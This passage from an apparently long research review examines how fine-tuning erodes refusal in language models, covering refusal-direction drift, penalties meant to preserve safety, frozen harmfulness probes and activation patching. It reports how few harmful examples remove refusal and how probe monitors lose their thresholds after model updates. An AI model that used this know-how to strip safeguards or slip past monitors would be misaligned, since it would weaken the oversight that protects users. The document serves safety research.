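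Published baselines suggest that the noise is small in some models and large in others. Joad and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of their prompts and found a mean cosine of 0.96 (about 16 degrees) with the direction from the full set, and a minimum of 0.90. But when they compared directions for the same contrast from different collections of prompts, the mean cosine was only 0.70. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports cosines above 0.9 between resampled directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of safety-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. Du and colleagues saw the most drift in the middle layers of Qwen2, so some of that drift might be noise, though this is less of a concern for the Llama models.

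A good baseline needs separate prompt sets. If a researcher uses the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, the two estimates share some sampling error, which can make them look more alike than they are. To avoid this, the researcher can split the prompts into halves A and B, then compare the direction from A in the starting model with the direction from B in the fine-tuned one. Dividing this cosine by the square root of the product of the two within-model cosines (A against B in each model) removes most of the effect of noise. For example, if the cosine between models is 0.72 and the cosines within them are 0.90 and 0.80, the corrected cosine is 0.72/√(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85. This corresponds to a turn of about 32 degrees, compared with 44 degrees before the correction. Du and colleagues report no baseline of this kind.

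### What the penalty holds in place

To test whether drift causes the loss of refusal, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. For each token in a training answer, they projected the activation onto the original refusal direction, scaled to length one, and compared the result with the starting model's projection for the same token:

loss = task loss + α × Σ |r̂₀ · xₜ − r̂₀ · x₀|

Here x₀ is the token's activation in the starting model, xₜ is its activation during training, and the sum runs over all layers and answer tokens. α sets the strength of the penalty. This regularizer restricts movement in only one direction per layer, while the guard-model regularizer described earlier restricted movement in 32 directions.

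The difference of means can still turn under the penalty. Suppose the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is 10 units long, and training adds a gap of 10 units in a perpendicular direction. Every projection onto the original direction is unchanged, so the penalty is zero, but the difference of means has turned by 45 degrees. The penalty also acts only on the answers in the training data, which are harmless, so it affects harmful prompts indirectly, through the weights the model uses for both. Still, Du and colleagues found that it brought the cosines closer to 1 in all three models, especially in the deeper layers.

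The penalty followed one of two schedules. In the first, it was light throughout training, with α at 0.1 or 0.2. In the second, it started strong, with α at 1 or 2, and was then removed for ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. The strong phase lasted about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2.

The safety tests comprised plain harmful requests from two sets and four kinds of jailbreak. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of a list of harmless phrases. The table gives the average success rate over the six tests and the accuracy on 500 reasoning questions:

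| Model | Measure | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Attack success | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Task accuracy | 41.6% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | Attack success | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | Task accuracy | 73.6% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Attack success | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |
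| Qwen2 7B | Task accuracy | 63.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

The light penalty prevented 59% of the rise in attack success in Llama-2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in Llama-3. The weak result for Llama-3 comes mostly from the jailbreaks. GPT-4o also scored Llama-3's answers to plain requests from AdvBench, which are closer to what this report means by refusal, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.11 to 2.64, while fine-tuning with the light penalty raised it to only 1.76. The penalty therefore prevented 58% of the rise in the score, about the same share as for attack success in Llama-2.

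Task accuracy barely changed, which makes it less likely that the penalty preserved refusal by stopping the models from learning, but keeping a strong penalty throughout training reduced the task gains.

### How far this shows that drift is a cause

The result supports the claim that movement along the original refusal direction contributes to the loss of refusal. But neither Du and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues compared their penalty with one on random directions, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit is specific to the refusal direction.

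Results from SWAT, one of the comparison methods, give some reason for doubt. SWAT first shifts more of the training to parts of the network that can be changed with little harm to safety, and it does not use the refusal direction. In Llama-3, it reduced attack success to 31.4%, lower than either version of the penalty in the table. The penalty did better than SWAT in Qwen2, and its early version did better in Llama-2.

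The evidence for early drift is that the strong initial penalty beat the light one in all three models. Adding a very light penalty after the initial phase gave no reliable further benefit. However, the two schedules differ in strength as well as timing. Applying the same strong penalty for four epochs after normal training would show whether timing matters. The initial phase also added epochs, but Du and colleagues found that extra epochs of ordinary fine-tuning made safety worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

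Penalizing only the last layer worked less well than penalizing all layers. In Llama-2, attack success was 48.3% with the last-layer penalty and 28.8% with the full penalty. This suggests that changes in earlier layers also contribute to the damage, and that correcting them just before the output is too late.

Du and colleagues also mixed in 1,000 safety examples, which further reduced the drift. With these examples and the light penalty, attack success was 17.0% in Llama-2, 12.5% in Llama-3 and 21.2% in Qwen2. Safety examples can restore refusal by themselves, so measuring the penalty's effect requires a comparison with a model that had the examples but no penalty. They report one only for Llama-2, where attack success was 35.3%. The penalty therefore lowered attack success by about 18 points in Llama-2, but its share of the improvement in the other two models is unknown.

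The light penalty helped less when Du and colleagues added 100 examples of answers to harmful requests to Llama-2's training data. It lowered attack success only from 67.1% to 56.0%, and the average harmfulness score on plain AdvBench requests was slightly worse with the penalty, 3.58 against 3.42. The strong initial penalty lowered that score to 2.72. A model trained directly on answers to harmful requests can apparently learn to give them without moving much along the original direction.

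*RefusalGuard* restricts more of the geometry by penalizing any part of an edit that lies in a subspace of several refusal directions. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations. It reports attack success close to that of the starting Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Because it differs from ordinary LoRA in both the training method and the penalty, comparing the two can't isolate the effect of restricting the geometry.

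### A model can refuse more while its direction turns

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found that some of their models refused more when their refusal direction had turned further, which suggests that drift by itself does not damage refusal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. During each task, they mixed in 500 replay examples: 350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

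In supervised replay, the model learned to give the refusals and helpful answers written in these examples. In distillation, it learned to reproduce the starting model's output scores on the same text. Averaged over three task orders, supervised replay left Mistral answering harmful requests 51.1 percentage points less often than before any fine-tuning, but also refusing harmless lookalike requests 53.4 points more often. Distillation changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points.

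Distillation kept Mistral's refusal direction closer to the original than supervised replay did, but the model trained with supervised replay refused more. This can happen because the angle measures only how far the direction has turned, and training that strengthens refusal can turn it as much as training that weakens it. Later layers can also adapt to the new direction.

After Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned with supervised replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado re-estimated the refusal direction and ablated it, but most of the refusal survived. The difference of means was no longer the direction that controlled most refusals, at least at the layer they tested. Its angle would then be weak evidence of whether the model still refuses.

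These results show that the angle alone can't be used to measure safety. They are still consistent with Du and colleagues' intervention, since drift might do damage when the training data contains no refusals.

### A direction that points back to earlier training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) use the model's training history to define a "reversion direction", which points from the safety-trained model towards a stand-in for its earlier state. They hypothesise that a long early phase of training establishes dominant patterns of behaviour, and that later safety training moves the model only a short way from them. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, would then tend to move the model back.

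The reversion direction, like the refusal direction, lies in the space of the model's activations, not its parameters. Poppi and Lukas measured the cosine between this direction and the movement of activations during fine-tuning. Unlike a high value of Du and colleagues' cosine, a high value here means that activations are moving along the reversion direction.

The cosine was already 0.429 after the first update and rose to 0.647 by step 20. Its square is the share of the squared movement that lies along the direction, so this share rose from 18% to 42%. At step 100, the cosine was almost unchanged at 0.648. These checkpoints show early training in much finer detail than one taken after a whole epoch.

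The cosines in all 24 combinations of run and step were above the 99th percentile for random directions. This baseline is easy to exceed because the random directions are drawn uniformly, while real activations vary mostly along a few directions. Random directions drawn to match that variation would be a stricter baseline.

The intervention is stronger evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction, the share of harmful outputs after fine-tuning was 8.5% (±1.5 percentage points) instead of 19.0% (±4.0), with little loss on the task. The difference is unlikely to be noise. But blocking also changed the final cosine from 0.648 to −0.211, whereas removing the movement completely would leave it at zero. The activations therefore moved somewhat away from the earlier state, which might explain part of the benefit. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that theirs is the only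 direction that matters for safety.

### A penalty for training on reasoning

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to write out long chains of reasoning, using 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of answers that fulfilled the request rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

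Zhu and colleagues also define their safety direction in activation space, but they compare answers instead of prompts. They paired each of 520 harmful AdvBench prompts with a refusal and with the start of a compliant answer, and ran both versions through the starting model. At each layer, the direction is the average activation at the end of the refusals minus the average at the end of the compliant openings. Every refusal used the same wording, so the direction may partly represent that wording, as they acknowledge.

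The penalty is the squared movement along this direction, averaged over a chosen set of layers:

loss = task loss + 0.5 × average of ((xₜ − x₀) · ŝ)²

where ŝ is the safety direction at each layer, scaled to length one. As in Du and colleagues' method, the penalty acts on the harmless training examples. To choose the layers, Zhu and colleagues looked for those where ordinary fine-tuning had changed activations on harmful prompts more than on harmless ones, as measured by CKA.

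In the 7B model, a penalty on layers 15 to 19 lowered the share of fulfilled requests to 11.3%, slightly below the starting model. The 3B model took more than one attempt. In the table, movement is the average along the safety direction, with negative values pointing away from refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge:

| Qwen2.5-3B | Movement, layers 20–26 | Movement, layers 27–35 | Harmful requests fulfilled | SafetyBench accuracy |
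|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| No penalty | −0.01 | −2.81 | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| Penalty on layers 20–21 | −0.94 | −5.37 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| Penalty on layers 20–26 | +0.09 | −3.01 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| Penalty on layers 19–32 | +0.04 | +0.16 | 10.0% | 69.6% |

Penalizing movement in layers 20 to 26 barely helped, because activations in the later layers moved as much as before, which Zhu and colleagues call displacement compensation. Extending the penalty to layer 32 restored the starting rate, which fits the view that movement along the direction causes the loss of refusal. But Zhu and colleagues chose the wider range after the narrower one had failed on the same safety tests, so the final figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

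The penalty on just two layers is harder to explain. It nearly doubled the average movement away from refusal in the later layers, yet the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than it did without a penalty. In the 7B model, extending the penalty from layer 19 to layer 23 nearly eliminated movement in the added layers but raised the share of fulfilled requests from 11.3% to 19.3%, so less movement does not reliably mean more refusal.

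A change in how the models answer may explain part of the effect. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model reasoned at length before 60% of its answers to harmful prompts. Of those answers, 39.2% were harmful, compared with 4.2% of the others. With the penalty, it reasoned at length before only 18% of its answers, and those answers were about as harmful as before. The penalty seems to have protected the 7B model largely by preventing it from starting to reason at length. The 3B model, by contrast, reasoned at length before every answer even with the penalty, yet only 10% of its answers were harmful.

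Reasoning performance didn't improve much even without the penalty. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's accuracy was 33.3% before fine-tuning, 35.7% after fine-tuning without the penalty and 31.3% after fine-tuning with it. The smaller model's scores were 29.7%, 28.6% and 25.9%. Scores on competition mathematics were mixed. Both models kept most of their original ability with the penalty.

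### Nobody tested an early forecast

None of these studies tested whether early drift or a property of the starting model predicts how much refusal remains at the end of the run.

Du and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 needed sixteen epochs of strong penalty, against four for the Llama models, because its original safety training was weaker. Qwen2 did have the highest attack success rate before fine-tuning. But under ordinary fine-tuning its rate rose the least, while Llama-3's rose the most, from the lowest of the three to the highest. Three models are too few to establish either pattern, and a model that starts with a higher attack success rate has less room to get worse.

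Poppi and Lukas's early measurements are better timed for a forecast, but their cosine varied so little between runs by step 20 (reported uncertainty 0.021) that it can't identify which runs will lose more refusal. Comparing different starting models might show more variation. If their hypothesis is right, models that safety training moved only a short distance should revert more easily, and a researcher could measure that distance before fine-tuning.

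Zhu and colleagues report correlations of 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model between a prompt's movement along the safety direction and the change in its answer's harmfulness. These correlations compare prompts within a finished run, so they don't show that movement can predict harmfulness in advance. They also exclude the roughly two-thirds of prompts whose harmfulness score did not change. The sign is unclear too, because positive movement in their notation is towards refusal. A positive correlation would therefore mean that movement towards refusal went with more harmful answers, unless they counted a fall in harmfulness as a positive change.

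*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) looks for predictors in weight space. In a preregistered experiment, Paul measured properties such as stable rank and the alignment of main directions in 38 sets of trained LoRA matrices for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These matrices exist only after fine-tuning, so the method, like *RAS*, can only screen finished models.

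Zhu and colleagues measured one possible predictor that doesn't require any fine-tuning. In each starting model, they computed a direction separating correct from incorrect reasoning and compared it with the safety direction, after adjusting for the uneven variation of activations. The cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model, so moving towards better reasoning would tend to move the model away from refusal.

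Other models in the same study became safer. After fine-tuning on examples from the same reasoning collection, the share of harmful requests fulfilled fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B. Two runs of Qwen2.5-14B also ended slightly safer than they began. But Zhu and colleagues report the cosine only for the two models that became less safe. If it were just as negative in the others, it would not predict which models become less safe. The 14B model almost never adopted extended reasoning, so counting how often a model starts to reason at length early in the run might predict the outcome better than either direction.

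## Six chat models that still separate the prompts after refusal is gone

When fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction, harmful and harmless prompts may still lie far apart along a different direction. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a team from Korea University, Zoom and Yonsei University fine-tuned six chat models on harmful examples until they almost never refused. Probes trained on the starting models still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones. But pretrained models separate the same prompts nearly as well, so a model can have most of this separation without learning to refuse.

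### A probe trained before fine-tuning

The team trained rank-16 LoRA matrices on 5 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They did three runs at each training-set size and counted refusals on AdvBench prompts. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a standard refusal phrase and was coherent. The last column below gives the smallest training set that cut refusal to 20% or less in all three runs.

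| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after 100 examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0% | 5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91–93% | 0% | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 25 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 99–100% | 1–6% | 25 |

After the models were fine-tuned on 100 examples, Llama Guard 3 judged 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe, so the models were mostly complying rather than refusing in unfamiliar words.

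For each starting model, the team trained linear probes on last-token activations from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, at four depths between 30% and 75% of the way through the layers. The team then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompts. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 measurements (six models, four depths and three runs).

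These figures somewhat overstate the separation because the probes were trained on the same prompts, and anything they memorized still helps if fine-tuning leaves the activations roughly in place. For Llama, the frozen probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.997 after fine-tuning, higher than the 0.958 to 0.973 that probes achieved on unseen prompts before it. In a stricter test on Llama with new prompts, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. The separation is still there, but the low end is barely above the 0.813 that a classifier achieved on the same test from the words alone.

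*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found larger losses with frozen probes in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan tested the probes on new prompts after LoRA fine-tuning for general instructions, safety or privacy, and after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. For the harmfulness probes, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of measurements. Across all probe types, fine-tuning caused far more of these drops than quantization. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the updates had mainly moved the separation away from the old probes' directions.

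### Word counts and pretrained models

Vocabulary alone can produce a high AUROC, as Maruyama and Pace found with OLMo. To check for this, the team trained a classifier using only word frequencies, not model activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on unseen prompts. The frozen probes scored above 0.846 in 67 of the 72 measurements, though they had the advantage of being tested on familiar prompts.

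The team took both the harmful and harmless prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF to make them harder to tell apart. When they compared AdvBench with Alpaca instead, word frequencies alone separated the prompts with a score of 0.992.

The second control asks how much of the separation safety training adds. The team trained new probes on three pretrained models and their safety-trained versions, using the same prompts and exactly the same tokens, and tested them on prompts left out of the fitting. The ranges below cover four depths:

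| Model | Pretrained AUROC | Safety-trained AUROC | Examples needed to remove refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 | 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 | 25 |

The safety-trained version was better at every depth, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. AUROC understates differences near its maximum, so it helps to convert it to Cohen's d. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

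AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is Cohen's d. The average AUROC of 0.935 for the pretrained models corresponds to a d of about 2.1, and the average of 0.967 for the safety-trained ones to about 2.6. On this estimate, roughly four-fifths of the final separation was there before safety training. The word-frequency classifier's 0.84 corresponds to a d of 1.4, so vocabulary could account for much of it.

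Harmful fine-tuning could therefore erase everything that safety training added and still leave an AUROC above 0.9. The frozen-probe result shows that the prompts remain distinguishable, but it doesn't show that the part of the separation connected to refusal has survived.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives better evidence that pretrained models represent more than vocabulary. Tsatsos trained probes on four pretrained Qwen and Llama models using XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear both in safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and in unsafe ones, such as the same question about a person. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions and to reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained from the same pretrained models.

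The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on kinds of prompt they had not seen. The probes also beat text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20. But on a second test set they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, so some of what they detect is probably an alarming tone.

### Equal separation and unequal fragility

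The three models with pretrained controls also allow a small test of whether separation predicts how easily fine-tuning removes refusal. Their safety-trained versions have almost the same AUROC averaged over the four depths, about 0.967, but Llama lost most of its refusal after 5 harmful examples, OLMo-2-13B after 10 and OLMo-2-7B after 25. Saturation does not explain the matching AUROCs, because 0.967 is far enough below 1 for differences in separation to show.

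Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the team tried only five training-set sizes. In separate runs, OLMo-2-13B still refused too often after 10 examples to count as having lost refusal. But the contrast between Llama and OLMo-2-7B is large, and how clearly each model separates the prompts doesn't predict it.

The fragility score from *Skin-Deep* predicts no better here. Tulu and Qwen2.5-14B scored as more fragile than Llama and Yi, but removing refusal took 25 harmful examples for Tulu and Qwen and 5 for Llama and Yi. With four models, this reversal would occur by chance one time in six, and *Skin-Deep* tested the score only on harmless fine-tuning data.

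### How a threshold fails while the ranking survives

A probe needs a threshold to turn its scores into decisions. Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of −1.3 and harmful ones +1.3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the probe flags everything above zero. Now suppose fine-tuning lowers every score by two standard deviations:

| Invented case | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmless prompts passed | Harmful prompts flagged | Accuracy | AUROC |
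|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, threshold 0 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.967 |
| After fine-tuning, threshold 0 | −3.3 | −0.7 | over 99% | 24% | 62% | 0.967 |
| After fine-tuning, threshold −2 | −3.3 | −0.7 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.967 |

The shift leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But the old threshold now misses three-quarters of the harmful prompts, and lowering it by 2 fixes the problem completely.

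The fine-tuned models showed a similar pattern. The frozen threshold's accuracy ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 measurements, where guessing would give 0.50. In another comparison, with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, accuracy fell as low as 0.33. A probe that classifies every prompt as harmless would get that accuracy, so in those cases the scores had shifted towards the harmless side.

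The team measured each shift as the change in the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before fine-tuning. Larger shifts reduced the threshold's accuracy more (rank correlation −0.80), but much of this relationship is arithmetic, because if the ranking is preserved, moving the scores far enough past a fixed threshold has to reduce accuracy. The correlation is also not evidence that the shift predicts the loss of refusal, because refusal was close to zero in all 72 measurements.

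A new threshold recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The team set it using only harmless prompts, so that 5% of the sample would be flagged. On new prompts for Llama, this raised accuracy from 60% to 71%, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. If fine-tuning had shifted every score by the same amount, the new threshold would have recovered more, so fine-tuning must also have changed the shape of the score distribution or made the two kinds of prompts harder to separate.

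Ordinary updates can shift scores in the same way. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, each time training probes on one public model and applying them to its successor. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the update raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, though AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison.

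Scores can also move the other way. When Shire and Kim replaced Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with v0.2, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of these updates was meant to remove refusal, so a shift in a probe's scores is by itself weak evidence that a model has stopped refusing, though it is a reason to check the probe's threshold.

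### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model might still represent a request as harmful after it has learned to answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different tokens. They noticed that models refused much less without the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

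At each position, they found the cluster of harmful prompts that the model refused and the cluster of harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. Harmful prompts that the model had answered lay closer to the refused harmful prompts at the end of the instruction, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the end of the whole prompt. Harmless prompts that the model had refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect the content of the request, and the later one the model's response to it.

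Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, similar to the 0.16 reported for GPT-OSS. Adding either direction to harmless prompts made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions played different roles.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to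 "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement, because "No" is a refusal-like word. A direction that makes such words more likely would give the same result, whether or not it changed how the model judged the cake. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers say that the refusal direction mostly triggers refusal words and may not represent declining in any deeper sense.

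Consistent with the six-model study, Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the internal signal of harmfulness. They propose using this signal as a built-in safety filter, which could block a request even when the model would otherwise answer it.

The last token of the instruction may explain part of this stability. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured projections onto a harmfulness direction at that position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token's identity accounted for the projections. If harmful prompts in a test set tend to end in a bare noun and harmless ones in a full stop, fine-tuning would leave the separation in place because it doesn't change the punctuation. This would also place harmful prompts that the model answers near those it refuses. However, token identity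 would not explain why adding the direction changes a model's answer about harm, so the direction probably contains information about both the token and harmfulness.

The six-model study used the last token of the prompt, where prompts should cluster by whether the model refuses or answers them. A model that answers everything should therefore no longer put harmful prompts in a separate cluster, yet the frozen probes still ranked them above most harmless ones. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning moves both groups towards the harmless side and keeps their order. Each harmful prompt would then lie closer to the old harmless average, as expected for a prompt the model answers, but still score higher than most harmless prompts.

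Those shifts are harder to reconcile with a broader statement on Zhao and colleagues' project page that harmful fine-tuning also had minimal impact on the internal signal of refusal. If that signal can stay the same while a model stops refusing, it is not a reliable guide to the model's behaviour either.

### Putting the starting model's activations back

Probes can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The team used activation patching to test what the internal states control. They ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same tokens and, at one chosen layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the starting model's for every token of the prompt and answer. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then continued from the replaced activations.

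In Llama, patching at layer 12 produced refusals on at most 5% of harmful prompts. The rate was 77% to 91% at layer 15 and at least 90% at layer 18, close to the starting model's rate. The other models had similarly abrupt transitions. The team defined the transition depth as the first tested layer where patching restored at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer did. After training on 100 examples, this depth averaged 47% to 65% of the way through the network in five models and 81% in Yi.

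The average depth was the same after 50 and 100 examples in all six models, but usually shallower after fewer examples. The team tested eight layers per model, so each estimate could be off by a few layers.

The failure at layer 12 is the most relevant to separation because the patched state there contains everything the starting model has computed about the prompt up to that layer. Probes at the nearby layers 9 and 14 separate harmful from harmless prompts in the starting model with AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.972. Even with this state fully restored, the fine-tuned model answered nearly every harmful request. Its later layers no longer turned the distinction into a refusal, so clear separation is not enough to make a model refuse.

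Patching could also have produced refusals simply by disrupting the model. As a check, the team patched in states that the starting model had computed for other prompts. The table gives refusal rates for Llama:

| Source of the starting model's state | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful prompt | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| A different harmful prompt | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
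| A harmless prompt | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

States from harmless prompts hardly ever caused refusals, which rules out disruption as the main explanation. In the middle layers, a state from a different harmful prompt worked about half as well as one from the matching prompt. By layer 27, a state from almost any harmful prompt was enough to cause refusal, as if it had become a general instruction to refuse.

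Protecting the layers up to the transition depth during fine-tuning did not reliably preserve refusal. Restoring a clean state at one layer shows only that the later layers can still produce a refusal from that state. Fine-tuning could damage refusal at a different layer.

### Why one direction may restore little

Before fine-tuning, refusal in these models looked low-dimensional. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer cut refusal from 92–99% to 2–6% in the four starting models tested. This gives some reason to expect that restoring a single direction after fine-tuning would bring refusal back.

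To find out, the team subtracted the fine-tuned model's activations from the starting model's for 40 harmful prompts and found the direction that accounted for most of the difference. They restored only the part of the difference along that direction, then only the rest. The table gives the resulting refusal rates. The first two Llama rows are for a model trained for five passes with LoRA on more of its weight matrices. The next two are for a model trained for three passes with LoRA on the attention matrices only.

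| Model and layer | Whole difference | Largest direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, longer training, layer 18 of 32 | 90% | 35% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longer training, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shorter training, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shorter training, layer 26 of 32 | 95% | 0% | 7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
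| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 of 40 | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In OLMo-2-13B, one direction contains nearly all of what the patch restores, but in Llama and Yi it contains much less. One reason is that the method picks the direction with the largest change, which may not have the largest effect on refusal. Fine-tuning on harmful answers also changes the tone, format and opening words of a response. If the activations differ by 10 units along a direction for style and by 3 along one for refusal, the chosen direction will mostly represent style.

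That would explain the second row, where restoring everything else works much better than restoring the largest direction. It doesn't explain the rows for shorter training, where restoring either part alone has little effect. There, the later layers may need both parts. For example, if a model refuses when its total signal exceeds 4, and the two parts contribute 3 and 2, then neither part is enough alone.

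The team also tried adding the starting model's refusal direction itself, at various strengths and ranges of layers. The best setting for Llama restored refusal to only 37%. One setting for Qwen reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the starting model had refused. Ablation shows that the direction is necessary for refusal, but it is evidently not enough to make a model refuse only the right prompts.

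The damage was more concentrated in the weights. In four models, the team removed the two largest directions from each LoRA update after short fine-tuning on the attention matrices, and refusal returned to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%, but the largest directions also account for much more of the update's size, so part of the difference comes from removing more of the update. The repair was less effective after heavier training. With LoRA on more of Llama's matrices, it restored refusal to 85% after one pass over the data but only 34% after eight. A few directions in the weights can therefore cause most of the loss of refusal, at least early in training, even when the resulting change in activations cannot be undone along a single direction.

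## Two studies that find weak or shrinking separation

In the six chat models, frozen probes still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones after refusal was gone. Two other studies seem to contradict this. In one, harmful and harmless activations moved closer together as fine-tuning made a model more harmful. In the other, the two overlapped heavily in safety-trained models even before fine-tuning. The choice of measure explains most of the conflict with the second study but only part of that with the first.

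### Less separation as harmful answers increase

Q-realign, published in January 2026, is a method for repairing a fine-tuned model's safety while quantizing the model. It is based on two measurements taken at every layer. Spatial separability is a ratio that describes how well the activations of harmful and harmless prompts are separated. Semantic separability is the share of harmful prompts whose activations at that layer give an explicit refusal when decoded directly into text. Because it doesn't involve harmless prompts, semantic separability is closer to an early measure of refusal than to a measure of separation.

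The developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B for ten epochs, mostly with LoRA, on ordinary tasks with some harmful examples mixed in. Their harmful score is the percentage of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, according to a trained classifier. They plot activations for one series of models, apparently Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca:

| Model | Harmful score | Activations in the plots |
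|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | Clearly separated after a few layers, with harmful prompts in a tight cluster |
| Fine-tuned, no harmful data | 3.07 | Closer together, with some overlap and a wider harmful cluster |
| Fine-tuned, 5% harmful data | 40.38 | Closer again, with harmful prompts spread far beyond the old cluster |

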